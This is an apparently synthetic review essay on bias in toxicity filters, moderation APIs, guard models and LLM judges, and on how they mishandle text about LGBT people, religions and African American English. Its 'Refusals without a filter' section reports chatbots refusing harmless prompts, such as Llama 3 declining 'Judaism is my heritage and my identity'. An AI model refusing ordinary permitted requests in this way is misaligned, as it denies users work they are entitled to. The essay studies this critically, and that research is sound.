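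When a filter rejects a draft and the service retries, the user still gets a story, but the retries can change which story. Suppose the women are clearly a couple in 70% of the model's drafts and could just be close friends in the other 30%. If the filter wrongly flags 40% of the drafts about a couple and none of the others, and the service retries until a draft passes, the share of users who get the story about friends rises from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), or 42%. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this change, because the service refuses nobody, and a test of the model's loss would barely detect it.

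A chatbot may also refuse without a filter, because developers train models to decline some requests. Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from this training. Some systems use both. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the model reviews its own answer and adds a safety tag.

An output filter blocks text without changing the model. If it blocks stories about lesbian couples, a developer can restore them by changing the filter's threshold or policy, whereas deleting pages about such couples before training leaves a gap that only more training can fill. Output filtering is also more visible, because the user who asked for the story sees the refusal.

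### Harmless text that moderation services flag

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) report in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that OpenAI runs its moderation service on its models' answers before users of its standard web interface see them. To find out whose stories such filters would block, they sent about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly film and television episode plots, through five services: OpenAI's, Google's, Perspective, Llama Guard (Meta's guard model) and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They counted a plot as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds.

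The study's main measure divides a group's false positive rate by the rate for all texts. Among the longer texts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones overall, but it flagged those about men at five times that rate, the worst result for any group.

This odd finding probably has more to do with where the texts came from than with their being about men. Nearly half of the longer texts about men (384 of 784) came from a collection that OpenAI had built to test its filter, compared with 7% of those about LGBT people and less than 1% of those about straight people. Such a collection is likely to contain more borderline cases than Wikipedia's plot summaries.

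The researchers' regression is more informative because it adjusts for a text's length, any slurs, and the other groups it mentions. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios for the three services that give yes-or-no answers. A value of 2 means that a harmless text about the group had twice the odds of being wrongly flagged.

| Group the text concerns | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
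| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The table only partly supports the idea that filters penalise minorities. The expected pattern is clear for religion, and it also appears for sexual orientation with Llama Guard and OpenAI. But all three services were more likely to wrongly flag texts about white people than texts about non-white people, and disability made little difference.

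Many of the wrong flags on comments are also debatable. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 comments that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged and found biased remarks about a named group in 23. The annotators hadn't considered those comments toxic, but many developers would be happy to block them. Comments about Muslims or Jews may include more such remarks, so the high ratios for non-Christian religions don't prove that the services penalise the mere mention of a religion.

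Jigsaw's template sentences avoid this problem. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, and the service made almost no mistakes on Jigsaw's for most groups. But its false positive rate for LGBT terms was 3.6 times the overall rate. A high ratio doesn't mean that the service wrongly flagged many sentences, because a handful of errors will produce one if they all concern one group. Claude's ratio was 0.7 for LGBT terms and 5.2 for white people.

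The reasons for the flags also differed by group. Services tended to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. They flagged texts about gay people and texts about straight people as sexual, much as C4's blocklist had removed pages about either orientation. A filter could therefore block the story about two women because it is a love story. A tester would have to submit the same story about a man and a woman to find out whether the couple's gender matters.

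### Blocking the reply and missing the insult

A service that flags few harmless texts may simply flag few texts of any kind, so its false positives mean little without its false negatives. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, measured both using about five million queries sent in 2024. Some of the researchers later wrote *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The table compares results on comments from Civil Comments with results on sentences from ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implicit. In both tests, half of the texts were hateful or toxic.

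| Service | Civil Comments, harmless text flagged | Civil Comments, harmful text missed | ToxiGen, harmless text flagged | ToxiGen, harmful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(The paper gives 33.2% for the harmful ToxiGen sentences that OpenAI's service missed. That doesn't fit its reported accuracy of 70.3% on a balanced set, which implies about 54%.)

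Perspective hardly ever flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. It usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones (AUC 0.83), so a lower threshold would have helped. Google's service, by contrast, flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful. Its scores for this group separated hateful sentences from harmless ones no better than guessing (AUC 0.49).

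A filter that relies on the names of groups can flag a harmless comment and miss an abusive one in the same conversation. It will flag "Calling gay people sick is disgusting", which defends gay people, and may pass "People like that shouldn't be allowed near children", which attacks them. Someone who replies to abuse can then have the reply blocked while the abuse stays up.

Hartmann and colleagues tested for this reliance by swapping terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority in otherwise identical sentences. Harmless sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, enough to push some of them over a threshold. But terms for Latino people often scored lower than terms for white people.

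Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the services' mistakes. Replies to hate speech made up 6 to 9% of the wrongly flagged texts, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%. Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28% of the harmful texts that the services missed. Of the texts they read, the researchers judged 2 to 13% of those originally labeled harmless to be hateful, and 7 to 12% of those labeled hateful to be harmless.

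The filters often missed hostility towards disabled people. For LGBTQ people they made both kinds of error, flagging harmless mentions and missing implicit attacks. Averaging over all groups would hide these differences, as would reporting only one kind of error.

A user whose harmless request is blocked can reword it, but the new version may pass for arbitrary reasons. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested classifiers from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw and Clarifai on altered versions of the same texts and reported serious robustness problems. But some alterations may have changed how harmful a text was, in which case a different verdict would be correct.

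### Guard models and their written policies

Guard models should in principle be better at this, since a language model can use the whole sentence and follow a written policy. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, takes a policy and a text and answers whether the text violates the policy. Its score compares how strongly the model favours "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If *a* and *b* are the model's raw scores for the two words,

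violation probability = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels a request as harmful or not, without giving a category.

Even so, guards' verdicts can resemble those of the old word lists. When Stranisci and colleagues audited filters for training data, they also tested three guards: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The verdicts of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately with C4's list of sexual and obscene words (a kappa of about 0.5), and those of Llama Guard 3 agreed less (0.25).

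All three guards flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about people who are not transgender.

| System | Not transgender | Transgender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |

As with the training filters, these rates apply only to sentences that at least one training filter had flagged. The guards flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of ordinary web sentences. In this sample, sentences about transgender people contained listed words 1.6 times as often as the others, and a guard that reacted only to sexual vocabulary would show about the same gap. The guards may therefore not react to the word "transgender" itself, though Stranisci and colleagues don't test this explanation. Most of the flags may still have been unwarranted. The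 two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged, though their sample was not random.

Reclaimed slurs are harder for a guard to classify because the written policy can be ambiguous. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, and a friendly use of the n-word fits both descriptions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guards and general-purpose models on 300 posts that contained the n-word, an anti-gay slur or "b*tch". At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post, and in about 59% of the posts, most annotators considered the use reclaimed.

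WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Llama Guard nearly always gave "hate" as its category, whether or not the use was reclaimed, although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. The systems agreed with the annotators least on the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance.

Part of this failure comes from the test. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas Llama Guard and WildGuard received only the post. Nearly half of the posts (141 of 300) came from DynaHate, whose writers were trying to fool a classifier. The results for OpenAI's moderation service are even harder to interpret, because Chance and Chang describe it as returning numerical scores but also report explanations that it supposedly wrote.

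One experiment added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, without retraining the model. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

The drop was twice as large for the reclaimed uses, so the guard separated the two uses slightly better on average, although Chance and Chang call the drop uniform and say it didn't help the guard tell them apart. The result was still poor. A program that labeled every post reclaimed would get an F1 of 0.74 on this data, because most of the posts were.

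They also say that Llama Guard and WildGuard can't be steered in this way, which is too strong for Llama Guard at least. Stranisci and colleagues, citing the original Llama Guard paper, describe guard models as taking their list of harms from the prompt.

General-purpose language models make similar mistakes when they serve as filters. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a harmless sentence that described coming out to one's parents as both the hardest and the "most freeing" thing the writer ever did. Gemma 2 9B did not flag it. Filters can also err in the other direction. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) concludes that guard models are not good enough at detecting bias against particular groups to be used directly for that purpose.

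### Refusals without a filter

Even without an output filter, a language model may refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often this happens. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people, the highest rate, and 11.5% of those that mention Latino people. The earlier Llama 3 8B refused only 2.8% of a different set of harmless prompts, the sentence openings from BOLD, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the prompts.

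In one refusal, Llama 3 8B responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying that it couldn't provide a response that people might perceive as discriminatory or offensive. The model wrote this refusal itself, so replacing the output filter would not fix the problem. The models also blocked content unevenly, often protecting prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people.

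A single reply doesn't show that models refuse Jewish users more often than others. Testing that would require comparing replies to the same question from users who state different identities. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* instead compares prompts about groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* also studies requests about groups, which it distinguishes from requests by their members.

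There is little evidence on how output filters treat African American English (AAE). None of these audits of services or guards compared matched texts in AAE and White-aligned English (WAE). The closest figure is from Hartmann and colleagues, who attributed 1 to 7% of the wrongly flagged texts to dialect. The poor results for the n-word are also relevant to AAE, but they concern a single word.

The evidence that models answer AAE prompts differently is stronger, and it points to training rather than filters. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that the readability of models' answers varied with the dialect of the question. The researchers then gave the same AAE questions to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and to an "uncensored" version without the safety measures. The uncensored version's accuracy was only 1% lower, and the dialect-dependent style of its answers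 was more pronounced. If safety training had caused the difference, removing it should have reduced the difference.

The experiment tested one small model, and whoever uncensored it may have changed other things too. It also measured only accuracy and style, so it doesn't show whether models refuse AAE prompts more often.

Reward models are a more likely source of the dialect effect, since Mire and colleagues found that these models steer conversations towards WAE even when the prompt is in AAE. A chatbot trained on reward-model scores would learn to answer in standard English, and would still do so with every filter switched off. The base model may already have this tendency, because its training data contains so little AAE.

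Researchers can separate these causes in an open model by running it with and without a filter and comparing the answers. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial chatbots. Lipphardt et al. (2026) report that chatbots' web interfaces consistently apply more restrictive moderation, which could come from an additional filter or from hidden instructions to the model. Proebsting and colleagues mention an earlier audit of OpenAI's system, which suggested that GPT-4 might be moderating text as it wrote it. In such a system, the user who asked for a love story cannot tell whether a filter blocked it or the model declined to write it.

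## When a biased classifier also measures the result

Nobody can read millions of model outputs, so most of the evidence that filters make models less toxic comes from toxicity classifiers. If a developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data and to grade the finished model, the model will be graded as less toxic when it produces less of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

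### How mistakes turn into improvements

Suppose a classifier catches obvious abuse but misses politely worded abuse and wrongly flags harmless mentions of gay people. A developer tests a model on 10,000 passages (an invented number), filters the training data with this classifier, retrains the model and repeats the test.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious abuse (flagged) | 300 | 30 |
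| Polite abuse (missed) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless mentions of gay people (flagged) | 100 | 10 |
| Toxicity according to the classifier | 4% | 0.4% |
| Actual toxicity | 4% | 1.3% |

The classifier measured a 90% drop in toxicity, but the actual drop was about two thirds. A quarter of the measured drop (90 of 360 passages) comes from harmless text that the model no longer writes. If the model's only change had been to stop mentioning gay people in harmless passages, the classifier would still have measured a drop from 4% to 3%.

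Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this problem by filtering outputs with their own classifier, so that Perspective would not both filter and score them. But they filtered the training data with Perspective, which they chose because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. Their own classifier wasn't fully independent either, since it was trained on Civil Comments, a set of comments that Jigsaw had people rate for toxicity.

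RealToxicityPrompts, the standard test, also relies on Perspective scores to select its sentences, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider loop, in which researchers trained models using Perspective's scores as labels, tested them on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled, and graded them with Perspective.

### What human raters made of the high scores

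To check Perspective's scores, Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each combination of detoxification methods. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation, using a slightly adapted version of Perspective's rating instructions. Detoxified models rarely produced high-scoring continuations, so the researchers included extra ones and weighted the results to compensate. Chance-corrected agreement between the raters was 0.49, which is typical for judgements of toxicity.

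The raters confirmed that detoxification works. Their average toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the circularity doesn't make the automatic results worthless.

After strong detoxification, though, the raters found most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The paper's examples of high-scoring text include a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). With all three methods combined, only three samples scored above 0.75, so the result for that combination means little.

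Even an unbiased classifier would show some of this effect. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 19% of the flags are mistakes, and that share rises to about 71% if detoxification reduces toxic outputs to 0.5%.

More of the remaining flags concerned gay people than base rates can explain. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. The share of continuations above 0.5 that contained "Muslim" rose from 3.9% for the unfiltered model to 11.7% for the filtered one.

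As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 of these flagged continuations, chosen at random, and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear. The easiest way to improve this model's score further would be to stop it from using the word "gay". That would eliminate 30% of the flagged continuations, but if the 50 are typical, only about a third of the eliminated text would clearly have been toxic.

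If the main problem were using Perspective both to filter and to measure the result, its scores should have become less informative mainly where Perspective had done the filtering. The table shows how well each classifier's scores correlated with the human ratings.

| Model | Classifier used as the filter | Perspective's correlation | Own classifier's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 0.49 | 0.59 |
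| Strictest training filter | Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | Own classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | Both | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The training filter results fit this explanation, because Perspective's correlation fell much more than the other classifier's. The output filter results don't, because the researchers' own classifier did the filtering and its correlation held up, while Perspective's fell. Circularity therefore can't be the only reason that Perspective's scores became less informative. With 300 samples per model, the correlations are also imprecise.

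The human ratings are not a neutral standard either. The raters followed instructions written for Perspective and received no information about dialect. The researchers acknowledge that some raters may not have known that African Americans reclaim certain offensive words. Agreement with these raters therefore shows only that a classifier reproduces their judgements, which may be unfair.

### Prompts in two dialects

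Welbl and colleagues also had their models continue tweets written in African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE). The first two rows show the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last two show the average human toxicity rating, with its standard error.

| Measure and model | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
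| Perspective, strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, unfiltered model | 0.11 (± 0.04) | 0.10 (± 0.02) |
| Human raters, strictest training filter | 0.02 (± 0.03) | 0.04 (± 0.04) |

Perspective rated text generated from AAE prompts as toxic more often, both before and after filtering, but the human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects. This is probably because the model continued AAE prompts in AAE and Perspective gave the dialect higher toxicity scores, as toxicity classifiers often do.

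But the human test, with only 100 continuations for each model and dialect, was too small to establish this. For the unfiltered model, the human ratings are compatible with AAE prompts producing anything from about 8 percentage points less toxic text to 10 points more.

The two measures also aren't directly comparable, because one uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other uses the average. If every continuation had the same independent chance of scoring above 0.5, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to about 5% and 3.5% of single continuations. A difference of about 1.5 percentage points per continuation could therefore produce the classifier's large gap, and 100 human-rated samples could not detect a difference that small. But some prompts provoke toxic text far more than others, so the difference per continuation may be larger. The test is a reason to distrust the classifier's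 gap, but it doesn't show that the gap was false.

### What relying on Perspective cost researchers

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, usually as a baseline for other classifiers. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 in connection with filtering training data. The remaining 18 criticised it.

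Each paper went into only one category, so the counts don't show how many projects used Perspective for both filtering and grading. The researchers acknowledge that their claim of a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and that they didn't measure the loop's size.

They found three main problems. First, researchers made claims the tool couldn't support, for instance by using toxicity scores to measure hate speech or political incivility. In one study they cite, which compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of incivility, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

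The second was that results changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old texts again. In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of openings that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. (The paper calls this a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%.)

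They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs.

Retraining Perspective can also make a new detoxification method look better than it is. For UDDIA, a method from late 2022, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt averaged 0.33 in the original paper and 0.24 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. Researchers who score their own method with the latest version of Perspective but copy older methods' scores from earlier papers will mistake part of the effect of retraining for an improvement from their method.

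Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective reduced its mistakes about words such as "homosexual", but it also complicates comparisons between groups. If a paper from 2023 reports a smaller gap between AAE and WAE than one from 2020, either the language model or Perspective may have improved. Rescoring all the texts together would show which, but this will only be possible until Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

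The third drawback was that outsiders could measure disparities but not explain them. Jigsaw didn't publish who the raters were or exactly which comments they saw. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers therefore can't tell whether Perspective over-flags AAE because of the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### Requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from these failures.

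| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version number and a record of the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests for each language |
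| Independence | Open-source code, no control by one vendor, and separation from the systems under test |
| Transparency | Public model weights, training data and rating instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with the affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published corrections |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions |

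The independence requirement addresses the circularity directly by ruling out the use of one tool to both label training data and grade the resulting models. Contextuality would help with reclaimed slurs in human conversations, but less with model outputs. A language model doesn't belong to any group, and Welbl and colleagues considered it unsafe for a model to use reclaimed terms even when group members can use them safely.

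Hartmann and colleagues compared existing classifiers based on their documentation, without running tests, and found that none meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirement. The name of OpenAI's moderation service always points to the latest model, so its scores can shift as Perspective's did. With open guard models, whoever writes the policy in the prompt defines harm. The open classifier Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Grading a Perspective-filtered model with Detoxify would therefore probably repeat some of Perspective's mistakes.

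To preserve a record of Perspective, the researchers published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. The archive includes Civil Comments, RealToxicityPrompts and the template sentences with identity terms from Dixon and colleagues. It doesn't list the tweet corpus of Blodgett and colleagues, which most of the AAE tests use. The researchers recommend the archive only for historical comparisons.

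### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use large language models to judge toxicity. Recent tests suggest that these models correct some of the old errors and repeat others.

The most encouraging results are for mentions of identities. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese developers on 421 sentence templates, filling in each with the names of seven groups, including gay people, Muslims and disabled people. When only the group name changed, the differences between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless sentences largely disappeared. The models still over-flagged reclaimed slurs. The templates come from a public benchmark published in 2021, so the models may have been trained on them.

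The same models missed hostile text about some groups more often than others. Hy4 Preview failed to flag hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations tended to describe these sentences as personal dislike. They classified "women like you" as a reference to one individual, but the same phrase about trans people as abuse of a group. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic did not help. If such a model rated chatbots for safety, one that expressed contempt for women would appear safer than one that expressed it for Muslims.

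Dialect still affects toxicity ratings. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of short, angry messages. The messages in each pair had the same content, but one was in standard American English and the other had features of AAE such as habitual "be" and the dropped copula. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points.

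All the models rated the same 20 pairs, so the result isn't 18 independent confirmations. Törnberg also made the AAE versions by adding features from a list, and speakers of the dialect might have phrased them differently. Still, the pairs isolate dialect much better than collections of unrelated tweets do.

Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a judge with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such a bias. If 2% of a 500-text sample is in AAE, a gap of 9 percentage points means about one extra flag among those ten texts, which would hardly change the overall agreement.

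Circularity can also arise when a chatbot learns from a reward model with the bias against AAE that Mire and colleagues found, and a judge model with the same bias then grades it. Avoiding AAE then raises both the chatbot's reward in training and its grade from the judge. A judge from another company may not be independent enough to prevent this. In Wang and Song's test, all four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. In many of these shared errors, the models counted abuse of individuals as hate speech and the benchmark did not.

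Changing the judge can also change the result, as retraining Perspective did. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared language models with human raters on social media comments. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and leniency). A developer who switches to a newer judge could therefore report lower toxicity for a chatbot that hasn't changed.

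*When Noise Fabricates Bias*, a 2026 study of four language-model judges, found that adding surface noise to texts, such as altered spelling, made the judges more likely to call them biased. The study tested stereotype detection rather than toxicity detection, and noise isn't dialect, but the result is a reason to test judges on informal writing before relying on them.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompts. Human labels are expensive at the scale needed to compare dialects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 5% and 3.5%, researchers would need people to rate roughly 2,800 continuations per dialect, compared with the 100 that Welbl and colleagues used. About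 62% of the raters in that study also said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

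## Whether the disparity is unfair

Measuring how much more often a filter removes one group's text does not show whether the difference is unfair. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain why the behaviour they called bias was harmful, or to whom. In one of its examples, researchers had treated toxicity classifiers' higher scores for tweets in African American English (AAE) as self-evident racial bias.

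Critics of toxicity filters do have reasons, though no single paper sets them all out. Together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Much of the minority text that filters remove is harmless.
2. Removing it makes language models serve minority groups worse.
3. Worse service, or absence from what a model writes, harms those groups.
4. The benefits of filtering do not justify that harm.

The complaint is about disparity, so it holds only if the losses also fall more heavily on minority groups than on other people. A filter that deleted everyone's harmless text at the same rate would be wasteful, but not unfair in this sense.

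### How much of the removed text is harmless

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, text that hardly anyone would call toxic.

A defender of the list can point out that most of the removed pages sampled for "lesbian" and "gay" were offensive or sexual. Web text is abundant, so a developer might reasonably delete three harmless pages to remove seven bad ones.

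That reasoning works only for text that a developer has plenty of. When text is as scarce as AAE is in C4, each wrongly deleted page is a greater loss. "Much" also doesn't have to mean "most", because over a whole corpus even a minority of the removed pages can be a great deal of ordinary writing.

The premise is less certain for AAE, because people disagree about what counts as harmless. Welbl and colleagues suggest that disadvantaged groups may tolerate more offensive speech because of historical inequalities, but also that words acceptable to privileged people may offend those with less privilege. The three AAE speakers who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues often disagreed about which ones would be appropriate for a model to write.

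### Whether models serve the groups worse

Welbl et al. and Xu et al. found that filtering and other detoxification methods raised a model's loss more on AAE and on text about minorities than on comparison text. The best evidence against the premise comes from newer models. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye et al. (2025) had three models continue passages from interviews with Black Americans. Black American annotators then rated the models' continuations and the real ones, without knowing which were which, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

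| Statement about the text | Real speaker | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of AAE | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| It sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like someone mocking AAE | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| I would be offended if a chatbot said this | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

The researchers had expected the models to do badly, partly because AAE is probably rare in their training data. Any filtering by the developers evidently left enough AAE for the models to imitate.

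But the prompts told the models to write in AAE and gave them two to five real examples, which few users would do. Scoring far above real speakers on AAE features could also be a sign of exaggeration, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may find it excessive. When the models continued tweets instead of interviews, the annotators leaned slightly towards calling Llama 3's versions mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets).

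The study also didn't compare models trained with and without a filter, or test how well the models understand AAE. Its findings make the older results harder to apply to current models but don't contradict them.

A defender could fairly add that filters don't explain the whole gap in how well models serve AAE speakers, since AAE would be rare in web corpora even without them. That doesn't justify the part of the gap that filters add, and it is a bad idea to cut text that is already scarce.

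### Allocational and representational harm

Writers on this subject usually distinguish two kinds of harm, following a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

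Researchers apply these labels inconsistently to the effects of filtering. Dodge and colleagues call the exclusion of minority text from C4 an allocational harm, because the resulting models will work poorly for minorities and deny them the benefits of translation or search. Xu and colleagues say that detoxified models cause representational harm. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats the language model itself as a resource, which a developer allocates unfairly if it understands one dialect better than another. The 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues classifies performance differences as representational harm, while *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of writing tools, lists quality of service as a separate harm.

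It is more useful to ask what each finding shows and what someone would still have to establish.

| Finding | Kind of harm it points to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A word list removes more pages about gay people | Representational, if the model then omits or misdescribes them | Whether the model does so |
| A detoxified model continues AAE less well | Allocational, if people need the model for something important | Whether AAE speakers get worse help |
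| A classifier scores ordinary AAE as rude | Representational, because it treats the dialect as offensive | What the score is used to decide |
| A chatbot discusses Christianity but not Islam | Representational | How often users meet the refusal |

The last example comes from Xu and colleagues, who cite a report about Microsoft's chatbot Zo. They argue that silencing people's identities in this way can lead them to stigmatise themselves, with long-term effects on their health, but they didn't test this on users.

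A sceptic can accept all these findings and deny that they show harm. A user whose chatbot works slightly less well can still use it, and failing to give someone an equal benefit does not always harm them.

Blodgett and colleagues answer that representational harm matters in its own right, even if nobody loses a job because of it. Beliefs about which dialects are correct easily become beliefs about the people who speak them, and those beliefs help justify social hierarchies. Poor service can also matter a great deal in some settings, and *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* gives the example of health care, including mental health care. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* adds that other people lose too, because they hear less from the groups whose language a system handles badly.

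The claim that users lose opportunities still needs evidence, which researchers have been slow to collect. Of the 146 papers in the 2020 survey, 30 cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

### What poor performance costs AAE speakers

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 19 African Americans who use AAE, reported in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024). One studied Black patients and had to correct automatic transcripts of their interviews by hand, which slowed the research. Another had a daughter talk to the family's Google Home because it "never understands". Others changed their voices to sound whiter, typed instead of speaking, or felt like giving up on the technology.

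Some interviewees also took the failures as a judgement on their language. One asked why the writing tool Grammarly treats AAE as a typing error, saying "I meant what I said."

These accounts show why even a slightly worse tool can be a significant loss, contrary to the sceptic's view. If a person must correct every third sentence, the tool may save no time. Having to change how one speaks is also a burden that other users don't face, and a count of successful requests would not include it.

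The interviews don't show that toxicity filters cause such problems. They took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most concerned voice assistants and other speech recognition, which has its own large racial gap in accuracy. Sandoval and colleagues cite an earlier test in which several companies' systems had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The interviews also can't show how common the problems are, because Cunningham and colleagues asked directly about negative experiences and recruited some participants through a large technology company's message boards.

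Xu and colleagues had predicted that detoxified language models would force AAE speakers to switch to White-aligned English (WAE). The interviews make this plausible because people already did so when using other technologies.

### Understanding a dialect and speaking it

A chatbot can fail an AAE speaker by misunderstanding a question in AAE or by being unable to answer in it. Many users may mind only the first failure.

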